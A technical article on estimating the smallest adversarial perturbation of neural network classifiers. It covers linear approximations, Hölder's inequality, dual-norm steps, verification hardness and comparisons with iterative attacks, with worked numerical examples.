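# Estimating the smallest adversarial perturbation with linear approximations and Hölder's inequality, compared with iterative attacks

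## The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, and the change is usually too slight for a person to notice. The size of the change measures how robust the network's decision is at that input, because no smaller change can alter it. Computing this size exactly is impractical for all but small networks, so researchers approximate it. The fastest approximation replaces the network near the input with a linear function, then uses Hölder's inequality, a bound on the inner product of two vectors, to calculate the smallest change with a single formula. Slower, iterative attacks search for the change step by step and may run the network thousands of times on one image.

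Two groups came to the problem independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradient descent to alter malicious PDF files until malware detectors accepted them as harmless. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered images and named the results "adversarial examples". They reduced the accuracy of two small networks on handwritten digits to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half were still classified correctly, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes earlier attacks on linear spam filters.

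### Scores, margin and decision boundary

A classifier takes an input vector x of n numbers and returns a score for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a vector of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. These values are usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

For a change of decision, only the gap between the winning score and its nearest rival matters. Write c for the class that the classifier assigns to x. The margin function is

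g(z) = (score of class c at z) − (highest score of any other class at z),

where c stays fixed while z moves away from x. Suppose three classes have the scores 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3. Then c is the first class and g(x) = 0.6. If a perturbed image produces 1.5, 1.6 and −0.2 instead, g is −0.1 and the decision has changed. The points where g = 0, so that class c ties with a rival, form the decision boundary. Studies of robustness often put the true label in place of c. This makes no difference for an image that the network classifies correctly, and an image that it already gets wrong simply has a distance of zero.

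### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation r is also a vector, with one entry for each pixel value, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The 2-norm is the Euclidean length, and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute entry.

A small perturbation looks different in each norm. An infinity-norm of 8/255, a common limit for 32-by-32 images, lets all 3,072 values change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which appears as faint grain over the whole picture. If every value changes by the full amount, the perturbation has a 2-norm of about 1.7 and a 1-norm of about 96. A 1-norm of 1 is just enough to take a single value from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, it would change each value by a twelfth of a step, which rounding to whole steps would erase. A 2-norm of 1 also allows a single value to go from 0 to 1,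 or every value to change by about 4.6 steps. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) accordingly associate the 2-norm and infinity-norm with dense perturbations and the 1-norm with sparse ones. The 0-norm counts how many entries change, regardless of amount, and is not a true norm because doubling r leaves it the same.

### The minimum-norm problem and the fixed-budget problem

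The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest r that reaches the boundary:

minimise ‖r‖ₚ subject to g(x + r) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1.

Here p is the chosen norm, and the last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value in its legal range. The least norm, d(x), is the distance from x to the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for the 2-norm as a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class. The version above is untargeted, meaning it accepts any wrong class. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* that without the box constraint, the untargeted distance is the smallest of a set of simpler distances, one for each rival class. They also note that removing the constraint cannot increase the distance, so the unconstrained distance is a lower bound for real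 images.

The smallest perturbation r always puts x + r exactly on the decision boundary. If g(x + r) were below zero, some shorter vector in the same direction would already bring g to zero, because g is continuous and positive at x. The classes only tie at the boundary, so Chan (2020), in the lecture slides *Min-Distance Attacks*, advises adding a small extra step to get a clear misclassification.

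The fixed-budget problem sets the permitted size ε beforehand and asks how far the margin can fall:

minimise g(x + r) subject to ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1.

Biggio and colleagues chose the fixed-budget form because a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly, so an attacker does better with a confident misclassification. The least margin within ε is zero or negative exactly when ε is at least d(x). Solving the fixed-budget problem exactly for one ε therefore shows only whether d(x) is at most ε, but repeating this for different values of ε would find d(x) by bisection.

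The difference between minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks is larger over a whole test set. A robustness curve plots the share of images with d(x) > ε against ε. One minimum-norm attack per image gives the entire curve, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point for each ε. Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed the curve as a replacement for single thresholds. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that the ranking of two classifiers can depend on the threshold. In one comparison, on the colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, they tested a network trained on adversarial examples and another trained on a robust loss function. Under infinity-norm attacks of size 1/255, the adversarially trained network classified 62% of the images correctly and the other 57%. The figures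 were 32% and 43% at 4/255, and 8% and 27% at 8/255. (Their paper plots the share of errors instead, so its curves rise with ε.) Of 22 robustness papers that they surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one ε.

### Gradients, access and queries

Nearly every method for finding r uses the gradient of g, a vector that gives the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel value. A small step against the gradient lowers the margin. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, where the attacker knows the network's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who does not know the trained model but trains a substitute on similar data and uses the substitute's gradients. White-box access is the natural assumption when measuring the robustness of one's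 own network.

A forward pass computes the scores from the input, and a backward pass computes a gradient from the scores. Scionis and colleagues count each pass as one query, so computing g and its gradient takes two. Counting queries allows comparisons between attacks run on different machines, but it leaves out the arithmetic an attack does between passes.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

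If g were linear, the misclassified points would fill a half-space and the nearest one would be easy to find. The margin of a network is not even convex, and a single unit is enough to show the trouble. Take an input that consists of one number, ignore the box constraint, and let

g(z) = 1 − z/3 − (8/3) · max(0, −z − 1/2).

The max term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. At x = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is −1/3, so a method that goes downhill moves right and reaches the boundary at z = 3. To the left, the margin rises until z = −1/2 and then falls to zero at z = −1, so the true distance is 1, while the downhill search returns 3.

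One can be sure of the answer by treating the two states of the ReLU separately, since g is linear in each. It reaches zero at 3 when the ReLU is off and at −1, which is closer, when the ReLU is on. A network with m ReLUs can require 2^m such cases (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). The paper's test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 10^90 cases. The paper's solver, also called Reluplex, skips most of them by splitting a unit into its two states only when it has to. Even so, checking one input on a network of that size can take a few hours (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*).

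Complexity theory suggests that no general shortcut exists. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, but no known method finds that evidence in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. In their version, the evidence is the on or off state of every ReLU. Once those states are fixed, only a linear programme remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. To prove hardness, they translate a logical formula into a network that can produce a certain output only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The inputs are real numbers, so the construction must force each of them to be 0 or 1. Two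 ReLUs are enough to compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at those two values.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is still hard for networks with one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends this result to networks only four units wide. The problem is no longer hard if the number of ReLUs is bounded, or if there are none, in which case it is again a linear programme, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains.

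Those theorems concern networks and properties in general. For adversarial perturbations, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has a differently classified input within ε of a given x is NP-complete. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the 1-norm distance to within a factor of about ln n, where n is now the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is roughly 9.

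These are all worst-case results, and their proofs rely on networks built to encode logical puzzles, so a trained image classifier could be easier. Still, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that verification "remains an open problem". The benchmarks range from test networks with about a hundred parameters to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million, for which 18 questions share six hours of computing time. Each robustness question fixes the permitted perturbation size in advance, so an answer shows only which side of that threshold d(x) is on.

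### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Any misclassified input x + r inside the box gives an upper bound of ‖r‖ on d(x), regardless of how the attacker found it. An attack that finds no such input within ε doesn't prove that none exists, since a better attack might find one. A robustness curve drawn from attacks therefore lies on or above the true curve, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

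Even an upper bound needs some care, because minimal perturbations move inputs close to the decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues warn that floating-point rounding can change the classification of an input extremely close to that boundary. The competition's organisers therefore rerun every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment.

A lower bound requires a proof that no input within some radius changes the decision. Weng and colleagues obtain one by enclosing each ReLU between two lines. If the value y entering a ReLU can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, then its output lies between u·y/(u − l) and u·(y − l)/(u − l). Carrying these bounds through the layers gives a lower bound on the margin over a ball around x, and if that bound is positive, no input in the ball changes the decision. On small networks the certified radius was two to three times smaller than the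 exact distance, and the method ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Verification programs often combine proof with attack. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove that none exists, and returns "unknown" if both fail.

An estimate has neither kind of guarantee. Weng and colleagues classify CLEVER, a robustness score that draws on extreme value theory, as an estimate. The first-order approximation is also an estimate. It divides g(x) by the dual norm of its gradient, where the dual norm is the one that Hölder's inequality pairs with the chosen norm. In the one-number example, it gives 3 when the true distance is 1. It would be too small for a margin that flattens out on the way to the boundary.

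Marro and Lombardi measured how loose the upper bounds from attacks are in practice. They computed exact infinity-norm distances for about 2,300 images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and compared them with the best result from a pool of seven attacks. The pool overestimated the distance by 4.1% on the digits and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The full experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. With lighter settings, the attacks alone took about eight hours on one desktop machine and overestimated the distance by 4.7% and 2.0%. These results are encouraging for attacks, but the networks had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the figures leave out the 12% of digits and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the exact solver did not reach a proven optimum. Attacks may well do worst on those images.

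## The closed-form step: linearisation and Hölder's inequality

If the margin function g were linear, one formula would give the distance to the boundary in any p-norm, and another would give a perturbation of that length that reaches the boundary. Applying both to a network takes only two queries, one for the margin and one for its gradient.

### Replacing the margin with a linear function

Let w be the gradient of g at x. If class c has the highest score and class k the second highest, then w is the gradient of c's score minus the gradient of k's score. For a small perturbation r,

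g(x + r) ≈ g(x) + w·r,

where w·r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ is the inner product. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive a family of attacks from this expansion. The terms it leaves out shrink with the square of the length of r wherever g is smooth, so halving r cuts the error to about a quarter.

For a ReLU network the expansion is exact near x. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, use the fact that the network is linear as long as every ReLU keeps the on or off state it has at x. The margin is then also linear if the same rival stays in second place. Beyond that region, the error depends on how quickly the gradient changes. The gradient does not exist where a ReLU's input is zero or two rivals tie for second place, but these points have zero volume, and software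 uses the gradient from one side.

With the linear function in place of g, and without the box constraint for now, the minimum-norm problem becomes

minimise ‖r‖ₚ subject to g(x) + w·r ≤ 0.

Since g(x) is positive, w·r must be −g(x) or lower.

### The lower bound

Every p from 1 to infinity has a partner q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, or q = p/(p − 1). The number 2 is its own partner, and 1 pairs with infinity. Let N be the q-norm of w:

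N = (|w₁|^q + … + |wₙ|^q)^(1/q),

or the largest |wᵢ| if q is infinite. Hölder's inequality states that |w·r| ≤ N‖r‖ₚ.

Multiplying either vector by a constant scales both sides of the inequality equally, so we can assume that r has p-norm 1 and w has q-norm 1. When p is neither 1 nor infinity, any non-negative numbers a and b satisfy Young's inequality, ab ≤ aᵖ/p + b^q/q, with equality only when aᵖ = b^q. This follows from the concavity of the logarithm. Setting a = |rᵢ| and b = |wᵢ| and summing over all n entries shows that the sum of the |rᵢwᵢ| is at most 1/p + 1/q = 1, and |w·r| is at most that sum. When p is 1 or infinity, the result holds because replacing every entry of one vector by its largest absolute value cannot decrease the sum of the |rᵢwᵢ|.

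Any r that satisfies the constraint therefore has

g(x) ≤ −w·r ≤ N‖r‖ₚ, and so ‖r‖ₚ ≥ g(x)/N.

The first-order estimate of the smallest perturbation's p-norm is g(x)/N, the margin at x divided by the fastest rate at which the linear margin can fall per unit of p-norm. If w is zero, the linear margin is constant and no perturbation solves the linearised problem.

### The perturbation that attains the bound

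A lower bound is only the true distance of the linear problem if some r reaches it. That requires equality in both parts of the proof. Each product wᵢrᵢ must be zero or negative, so that nothing cancels, and |rᵢ|ᵖ must be proportional to |wᵢ|^q. Roth and colleagues prove the same condition in an appendix. Taking the p-th root makes |rᵢ| proportional to |wᵢ|^(q/p), and q/p equals q − 1, so

rᵢ = −t · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1)

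for some positive number t. To find t, substitute this into w·r. Since wᵢ · sign(wᵢ) = |wᵢ|, each term contributes −t|wᵢ|^q, and the total is −tN^q. This has to equal −g(x), which gives t = g(x)/N^q. The result is the dual step:

r = −g(x) · sign(w) · |w|^(q−1) / N^q,

where the sign, the absolute value and the power apply to each entry separately.

Because (q − 1)p = q, the vector |w|^(q−1) has p-norm N^(q/p) = N^(q−1). Multiplying it by g(x)/N^q gives a vector of p-norm g(x)/N, which equals the lower bound. The q-norm of w is therefore the largest value that w·v can take over all vectors v of p-norm at most 1, so the q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm.

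### The 2-norm, the infinity-norm and the 1-norm

For p = 2 the formula reduces to

r = −g(x) · w / N²,

with N the Euclidean length of w. The step points straight against the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe it geometrically, as the orthogonal projection of x onto the plane where the linear function is zero.

For p = infinity, q is 1 and |wᵢ|^(q−1) is 1 for every non-zero entry. The step is

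r = −g(x) · sign(w) / N,

with N the sum of the absolute values. Every input value moves by the same amount, up or down, however small its gradient entry is. Values whose gradient entry is exactly zero can stay where they are or move by anything up to that amount. Neither choice affects the linear margin or the infinity-norm of r, so the solution is not always unique.

For p = 1, q is infinite and the general formula has no direct meaning. Writing it as

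rᵢ = −(g(x)/N) · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ|/N)^(q−1)

shows what happens as q grows. The last factor tends to zero for every entry smaller than the largest, so the whole change falls on the input value with the largest gradient entry, and its size is g(x) divided by that entry. If m entries tie for the largest, the limit splits the change equally among them. Roth and colleagues note that any other division of the change among the tied entries is just as good. An attacker can pick one of them and leave the rest alone.

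### A worked example

Take an input of three numbers with g(x) = 1 and w = (3, −4, 0).

In the 2-norm, N = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 0.2. The step is −w/25 = (−0.12, 0.16, 0). The linear margin changes by 3 × (−0.12) + (−4) × 0.16 = −0.36 − 0.64 = −1, from 1 to zero.

In the infinity-norm, N = 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 1/7, or about 0.143. The step is (−1/7, 1/7, 0), and the change is −3/7 − 4/7 = −1.

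In the 1-norm, N = 4 and the distance is 0.25. The step (0, 0.25, 0) changes only the second number, which changes the linear approximation by −4 × 0.25 = −1. If the gradient were (4, −4, 0), the steps (−0.25, 0, 0), (0, 0.25, 0) and (−0.125, 0.125, 0) would all bring the approximation to zero with the same 1-norm.

For an in-between norm such as p = 1.5, we use the full formula. Here q = 3 and N³ = 27 + 64 = 91, so N is about 4.50 and the distance is about 0.222. The step is (−9/91, 16/91, 0), and the change is −27/91 − 64/91 = −1.

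All of these steps reach the same plane, and each is the shortest only in its own norm:

| Dual step for | r | 1-norm of r | 2-norm of r | infinity-norm of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | (0, 0.25, 0) | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p = 2 | (−0.12, 0.16, 0) | 0.28 | **0.2** | 0.16 |
| p = infinity | (−0.143, 0.143, 0) | 0.286 | 0.202 | **0.143** |

The distances in the different norms are much further apart for an image. Suppose a 32-by-32 colour image has a margin of 1 and all 3,072 gradient entries have size 0.01. The infinity-norm distance is 1/30.72, or 8.3/255, which is close to the usual limit for such images. The 2-norm distance is 1.8 and the 1-norm distance is 100. Random noise of the same infinity-norm, with a random sign for each value, changes the linear margin by only about 0.018 (one standard deviation) because the contributions mostly cancel, while the dual step changes it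 by 1. This is a simple version of the contrast Szegedy and colleagues saw between adversarial changes and random noise.

### A misprint and a check on the scores

Equation 9 in the paper by Balda and colleagues misprints the formula, with N^(q−1) in the denominator instead of N^q. With the gradient above and p = 2, the printed version gives the step (−0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 instead of 0.2 and brings the linear margin to −4 instead of zero. The exponent q − 1 is correct in the paper's equation 6, which gives a step of fixed length ε. Setting ε to g(x)/N in that equation gives the minimum-norm step, and the misprint probably arose from setting ε to g(x) alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues print the correct exponent.

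The misprinted step always has p-norm g(x), regardless of the gradient. That cannot be right, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 changes none of its decisions but would make the step ten times longer. In the correct formula, g(x) and N grow by the same factor, so the step doesn't change. When N is below 1, the misprinted step is too short rather than too long and stops before the boundary, so code that copies it may wrongly report that an attack failed.

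However, the formula's estimate can change when the scores are transformed, even if every decision stays the same. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves the order of the classes and therefore every decision. For a linear classifier with two classes and a raw margin of m, the gap between the two probabilities is tanh(m/2). Dividing this gap by the q-norm of its gradient gives sinh(m)/N, where N is the q-norm of the raw margin's gradient. The true distance is m/N, so the estimate from probabilities is 18% too large at m = 1 and about 15 times the true distance at m = 5. Balda and colleagues describe their score functions as probabilities of class membership, but raw scores are the safer choice for a single linear step.

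### Choosing among several classes

The margin g compares class c only with the runner-up. The runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest one, since another class can have a lower score but a gap to c that shrinks faster as the input changes.

Suppose rival class A scores 1 below class c at x, and the gradient of this gap has a q-norm of 2. Rival B scores 1.5 below c, and the gradient of its gap has a q-norm of 5. The distance to A's boundary is 1/2 = 0.5, and the distance to B's is 1.5/5 = 0.3. The smallest perturbation that changes the decision therefore leads to B, although A has the higher score at x.

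Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive the general rule for a classifier with linear scores. The inputs assigned to class c fill a polyhedron with at most one face for each rival class. Crossing any face leaves the polyhedron, so the distance to the outside is the distance to the nearest face. For each rival, one divides the gap in scores by the q-norm of the gap's gradient, then takes the dual step for the rival with the smallest ratio. This is the linear case of Brau and colleagues' result on untargeted distances.

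With several classes, the first-order estimate should therefore be the smallest ratio. In the example, applying the formula to g alone gives 0.5. This is too large, even though every score is linear, because g has a kink where B overtakes A. Balda and colleagues linearise the margin directly in their attack, so their estimate has this weakness.

Which rival is nearest can also depend on the norm. Suppose rivals A and B both trail by 1, A with the gradient (3, −4, 0) from the worked example and B with the gradient (0, 0, 4.8). B's distance is 1/4.8, about 0.208, in every norm, because its gradient has only one non-zero entry. A's distance is 0.25 in the 1-norm and 0.2 in the 2-norm. An attacker should therefore aim for B to minimise the 1-norm and for A to minimise the 2-norm.

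Comparing all rivals takes one backward pass for each, so a classifier with 100 classes needs 99 backward passes and one forward pass, or 100 queries instead of two. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that comparing only four rivals on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, made their attack more than 14 times faster and no less accurate.

### When the linear problem has no solution within a budget

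Balda and colleagues start from a stricter problem than the minimum-norm one. They look for a perturbation that changes the decision of the linearised classifier and also stays small enough to escape notice:

g(x) + w·r < 0 and ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε.

By their first theorem, no such r exists if εN < g(x), that is, if the budget ε is smaller than the first-order estimate. Hölder's inequality gives w·r ≥ −εN for every r within the budget, so the linear margin is at least g(x) − εN, which is positive. The condition is nearly the best possible, because if εN > g(x), a step of length ε in the direction of the dual step solves the problem. If εN = g(x), the margin can reach zero but not go below it. The same result appears in an earlier paper, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018), by Balda, Behboodi and Mathar.

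In the worked example with the infinity-norm, N is 7. A budget of 0.1 can lower the linear margin only to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so there is no solution within that budget. A budget of 0.2 can lower it to −0.4.

Balda and colleagues conclude that an adversarial perturbation must have a p-norm of at least g(x)/N. This holds if the margin is linear, but not in general. In the one-number ReLU example, the first-order estimate was 3, so the linear problem has no solution with a budget of 2, even though moving the input to −1 reaches the real boundary.

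Since the two conditions may conflict, Balda and colleagues drop one and treat it as the quantity to minimise. Dropping the budget gives the minimum-norm problem and the dual step. Keeping the budget and minimising the linear margin gives

r = −ε · sign(w) · |w|^(q−1) / N^(q−1),

which points in the same direction as the dual step and has length ε. The margin it leaves is g(x) − εN. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, use this expression for the lowest margin of a linear model within a budget, where it is exact. For p = infinity the step is simply −ε · sign(w), and applying the same idea to the training loss, which the attacker wants to raise, gives the fast gradient sign method.

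Balda and colleagues present their framework as a common description of attacks that had looked separate. Each attack linearises a function, which may be the margin or the training loss. It takes the linear step once or repeats it from each new point, and it computes the first gradient at x or at a random point nearby. DeepFool, for example, linearises the gaps between scores, repeats the step and starts at x. The framework also provides a measure of robustness, the average of g(x)/N over a test set. Computing this average takes much less computation than attacking every image, but the result inherits the error of the linear approximation.

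### Earlier results and other uses

The formula is older than research on adversarial images. Dbouk and Shanbhag credit the p-norm projection of a point onto a plane to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis in a journal of mathematical analysis, and restate it with the same distance and step. Mangasarian (1997), who was studying planes that separate two sets of points, published an explicit projection for any norm, in terms of its dual norm, in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*. His version also covers norms that weight inputs unequally, which is useful when some changes are harder for an attacker to make.

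Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cover the p-norm version of DeepFool in a few lines. They state the step and explain in a footnote that Hölder's inequality gives a lower bound on the norm of the perturbation. Roth and colleagues give a full proof for the step of length 1.

Dbouk and Shanbhag use the dual step against a defence that picks one of several classifiers at random for each input. The usual attack on such a defence follows the gradient of the average loss. They show that this can fail with two linear classifiers that have opposite weights and the same positive offset. At an input where their scores are equal, the two gradients cancel and the attack never moves, although a dual step towards either boundary would fool one of the classifiers. Their attack considers each classifier's nearest boundary in turn. Against a pair of small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with an infinity-norm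 budget of 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 40.7%, while the attack on the average loss reduced it to 61.1%.

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, use the distance to guide a search for the lowest-cost sequence of changes that makes a Twitter bot account pass as human to a linear detector. The search algorithm, A*, is guaranteed to find this sequence if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. The closed-form distance meets this condition for a linear detector, and using it reduced the number of accounts the search had to examine by up to 32 times. For a non-linear detector they used the first-order estimate, which can be too high. This removes the guarantee, but in their test the search still found the lowest-cost change every time.

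### Pixel limits

The derivation left out the box constraint, so the dual step can take pixel values below 0 or above 1. Let the input in the worked example be x = (0.05, 0.5, 0.5). The 2-norm step (−0.12, 0.16, 0) would take the first value to −0.07. Clipping that value to 0 limits its change to −0.05, and the linear margin falls only to 1 − 0.15 − 0.64 = 0.21, so the decision does not change. The second value must therefore change more. The shortest step that reaches the linear boundary within the box is (−0.05, 0.2125, 0), with a 2-norm of 0.218 instead of 0.2.

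Pixel limits affect the 1-norm step most, because it puts the whole change in one pixel value. In the image with 3,072 gradient entries of size 0.01, suppose one entry is very slightly larger than the rest. The formula then gives a change of almost 100 in that pixel value, which can move by at most 1. A perturbation within the limits has to spread the change over at least 100 values, and over more if some start near the limit in the direction they need to move.

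Pixel limits are convex constraints, and Balda and colleagues point out that the linear problem can still be solved efficiently with such constraints added. The solution is no longer a single formula, however, so some later attacks build the limits into each step.

The Twitter study illustrates how much severe constraints can matter. Kulynych and colleagues sorted most account features into 20 ranges and coded each range as 0 or 1, so an account could only jump from one range to another. The smallest change that would actually fool the detector was up to 26 times the 1-norm distance from the formula, and up to 486 times when the detector had to be 75% confident that the account was human. The detector was linear, so none of this gap came from linearisation. The gap should be much smaller for images, because image files allow 256 levels for each value.

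## How far one linear step can be wrong

The first-order estimate uses the margin and its gradient at a single point. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so g(x)/N is the exact distance to the boundary. A neural network's gradient changes on the way to the boundary, so the real distance can be shorter or longer than the estimate. Determining by how much requires information about the gradient at other points.

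### Three margins with the same slope

Let g(t) be the margin after moving a distance t from x in the direction of the dual step, and consider three possibilities:

| g(t) | First-order estimate | Real crossing | Margin at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t − 0.2t² | 1 | 0.854 | −0.2 |
| 1 − t + 0.2t² | 1 | 1.382 | 0.2 |
| 1 − t + 0.3t² | 1 | none | 0.3 |

All three cases start with a margin of 1 and a slope of −1, so the linear estimate is 1 in each. In the first case, the slope gets steeper, so the linear step changes the decision but is 17% longer than necessary. In the second, the slope flattens and the step stops short of the boundary. In the third, the margin falls to 1/6 at t = 5/3 and then rises again, so there is no boundary in this direction, although there may be one in another.

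The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on d(x). If one more forward pass shows that the decision has changed at the end of the step, and every pixel value there is in range, then the estimate is an upper bound.

### A lower bound from the rate of change

To get a lower bound, suppose the gradient of g changes at a rate of at most M, meaning that the q-norm of ∇g(y) − ∇g(z) is at most M‖y − z‖ₚ for any two points y and z near x. For the 2-norm, M is the largest curvature of g in any direction.

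At a fraction s of the way from x to x + r, the gradient differs from w by at most Ms‖r‖ₚ in the q-norm. By Hölder's inequality, the margin falls at that point by at most N‖r‖ₚ + Ms‖r‖ₚ² per unit of s. Integrating from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

g(x + r) ≥ g(x) − N‖r‖ₚ − (M/2)‖r‖ₚ².

The right-hand side is positive for small r, and it first reaches zero at the positive root of a quadratic equation. No shorter perturbation can change the decision, so

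d(x) ≥ 2g(x) / (N + √(N² + 2M·g(x))).

When M = 0, the bound reduces to g(x)/N. In the first example, g(x) and N are both 1 and the slope changes by 0.4 per unit of distance, so M = 0.4 and the bound is 2/(1 + √1.8) = 0.854. This is exactly where the crossing occurs, so no larger lower bound can follow from g(x), N and M alone. The second example has the same M and the same bound, and its actual crossing is farther away, at 1.382.

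The same reasoning gives an upper bound if one moves in the direction of the dual step. The margin after a distance t is at most g(x) − Nt + Mt²/2, which reaches zero by

t = 2g(x) / (N + √(N² − 2M·g(x))),

provided that 2M·g(x) is no larger than N². For M = 0.4 this is 1.382, the crossing in the second example. In the third example M is 0.6, so 2M·g(x) is 1.2 and N² is only 1. The condition fails, and the upper bound disappears.

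The ratio M·g(x)/N² determines how wrong the estimate can be. It is the largest possible change in the gradient over the estimated distance, relative to the gradient. If the ratio is 0.1, the true distance is between 95% and 106% of the estimate. At 0.4 the range is 85% to 138%, and above 0.5 there is only a lower limit on the true distance. Since g(x) shrinks as x approaches the boundary, the linear step is most accurate for the inputs that are easiest to attack.

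M is hard to find because it has to hold at every point the perturbation might reach and cover the worst direction, even if the network is nearly linear in all the others. Trained networks may well be like this. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) cites an experiment by Fawzi and colleagues in which the decision boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. A bound based on M would then be pessimistic for most perturbations. A ReLU network has no finite M, because its gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

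### Linear regions of ReLU networks

The gradient of a ReLU network does not change between these jumps. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes how the input space divides into polytopes, called linear regions. Each region contains the inputs that produce one pattern of on and off ReLUs. Inside a region, the input of every ReLU is a linear function of x, so each ReLU keeps its state as long as one linear inequality holds, and the region is the set of points that satisfy all of these inequalities. The description also covers max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, if one adds the inequalities that keep the same value largest.

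It is tempting to conclude that the estimate is exact whenever the linear step stays inside the region of x. That is only half of the condition. If the step ends inside the region, its end point lies on the real boundary and the estimate is an upper bound. If the nearest boundary point is inside the region, the margin is linear all the way to it. Hölder's inequality then applies, and the estimate is a lower bound. The estimate is exact if both points are in the region. (This assumes that one compares all the rival classes, since the runner-up may change within a region.)

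The one-number network from the first section shows that the estimate can be too large even when the linear step stays in the same region. The step from x = 0 ends at 3, but the nearest boundary point is at −1, in the other region, so the estimate is 3 and the true distance is 1. The estimate can also be too small. The margin 1 − z + ½·max(0, z − ½) has a slope of −1 at x = 0 but only −½ beyond z = ½, so the estimate is 1 and the true distance is 1.5.

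Both points are guaranteed to be in the region if it contains the whole ball around x whose radius is the estimate. The walls of the region are planes, so by the closed formula, the distance to each is the absolute value of the ReLU's input divided by the q-norm of its gradient. But this needs a backward pass for every ReLU, and the largest network that Croce and colleagues attacked had over 2.8 million neurons.

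The minimum-norm problem is convex within each region, but there are far too many regions to solve it in all of them. The attack by Croce and colleagues instead checks 400 or 500. It samples random points near the best boundary point found so far, solves the problem in their regions, and skips any pattern of ReLU states it has already tried. On networks trained to resist infinity-norm attacks, this search showed that established attacks had overestimated 2-norm robustness, sometimes by a large margin, evidently because gradient-based methods had missed closer parts of the boundary.

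### Bounding the gradient over a whole ball

Knowing how large the gradient can get is enough for a guarantee, even without knowing how fast the gradient changes. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use this to prove a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation for any classifier with continuous gradients.

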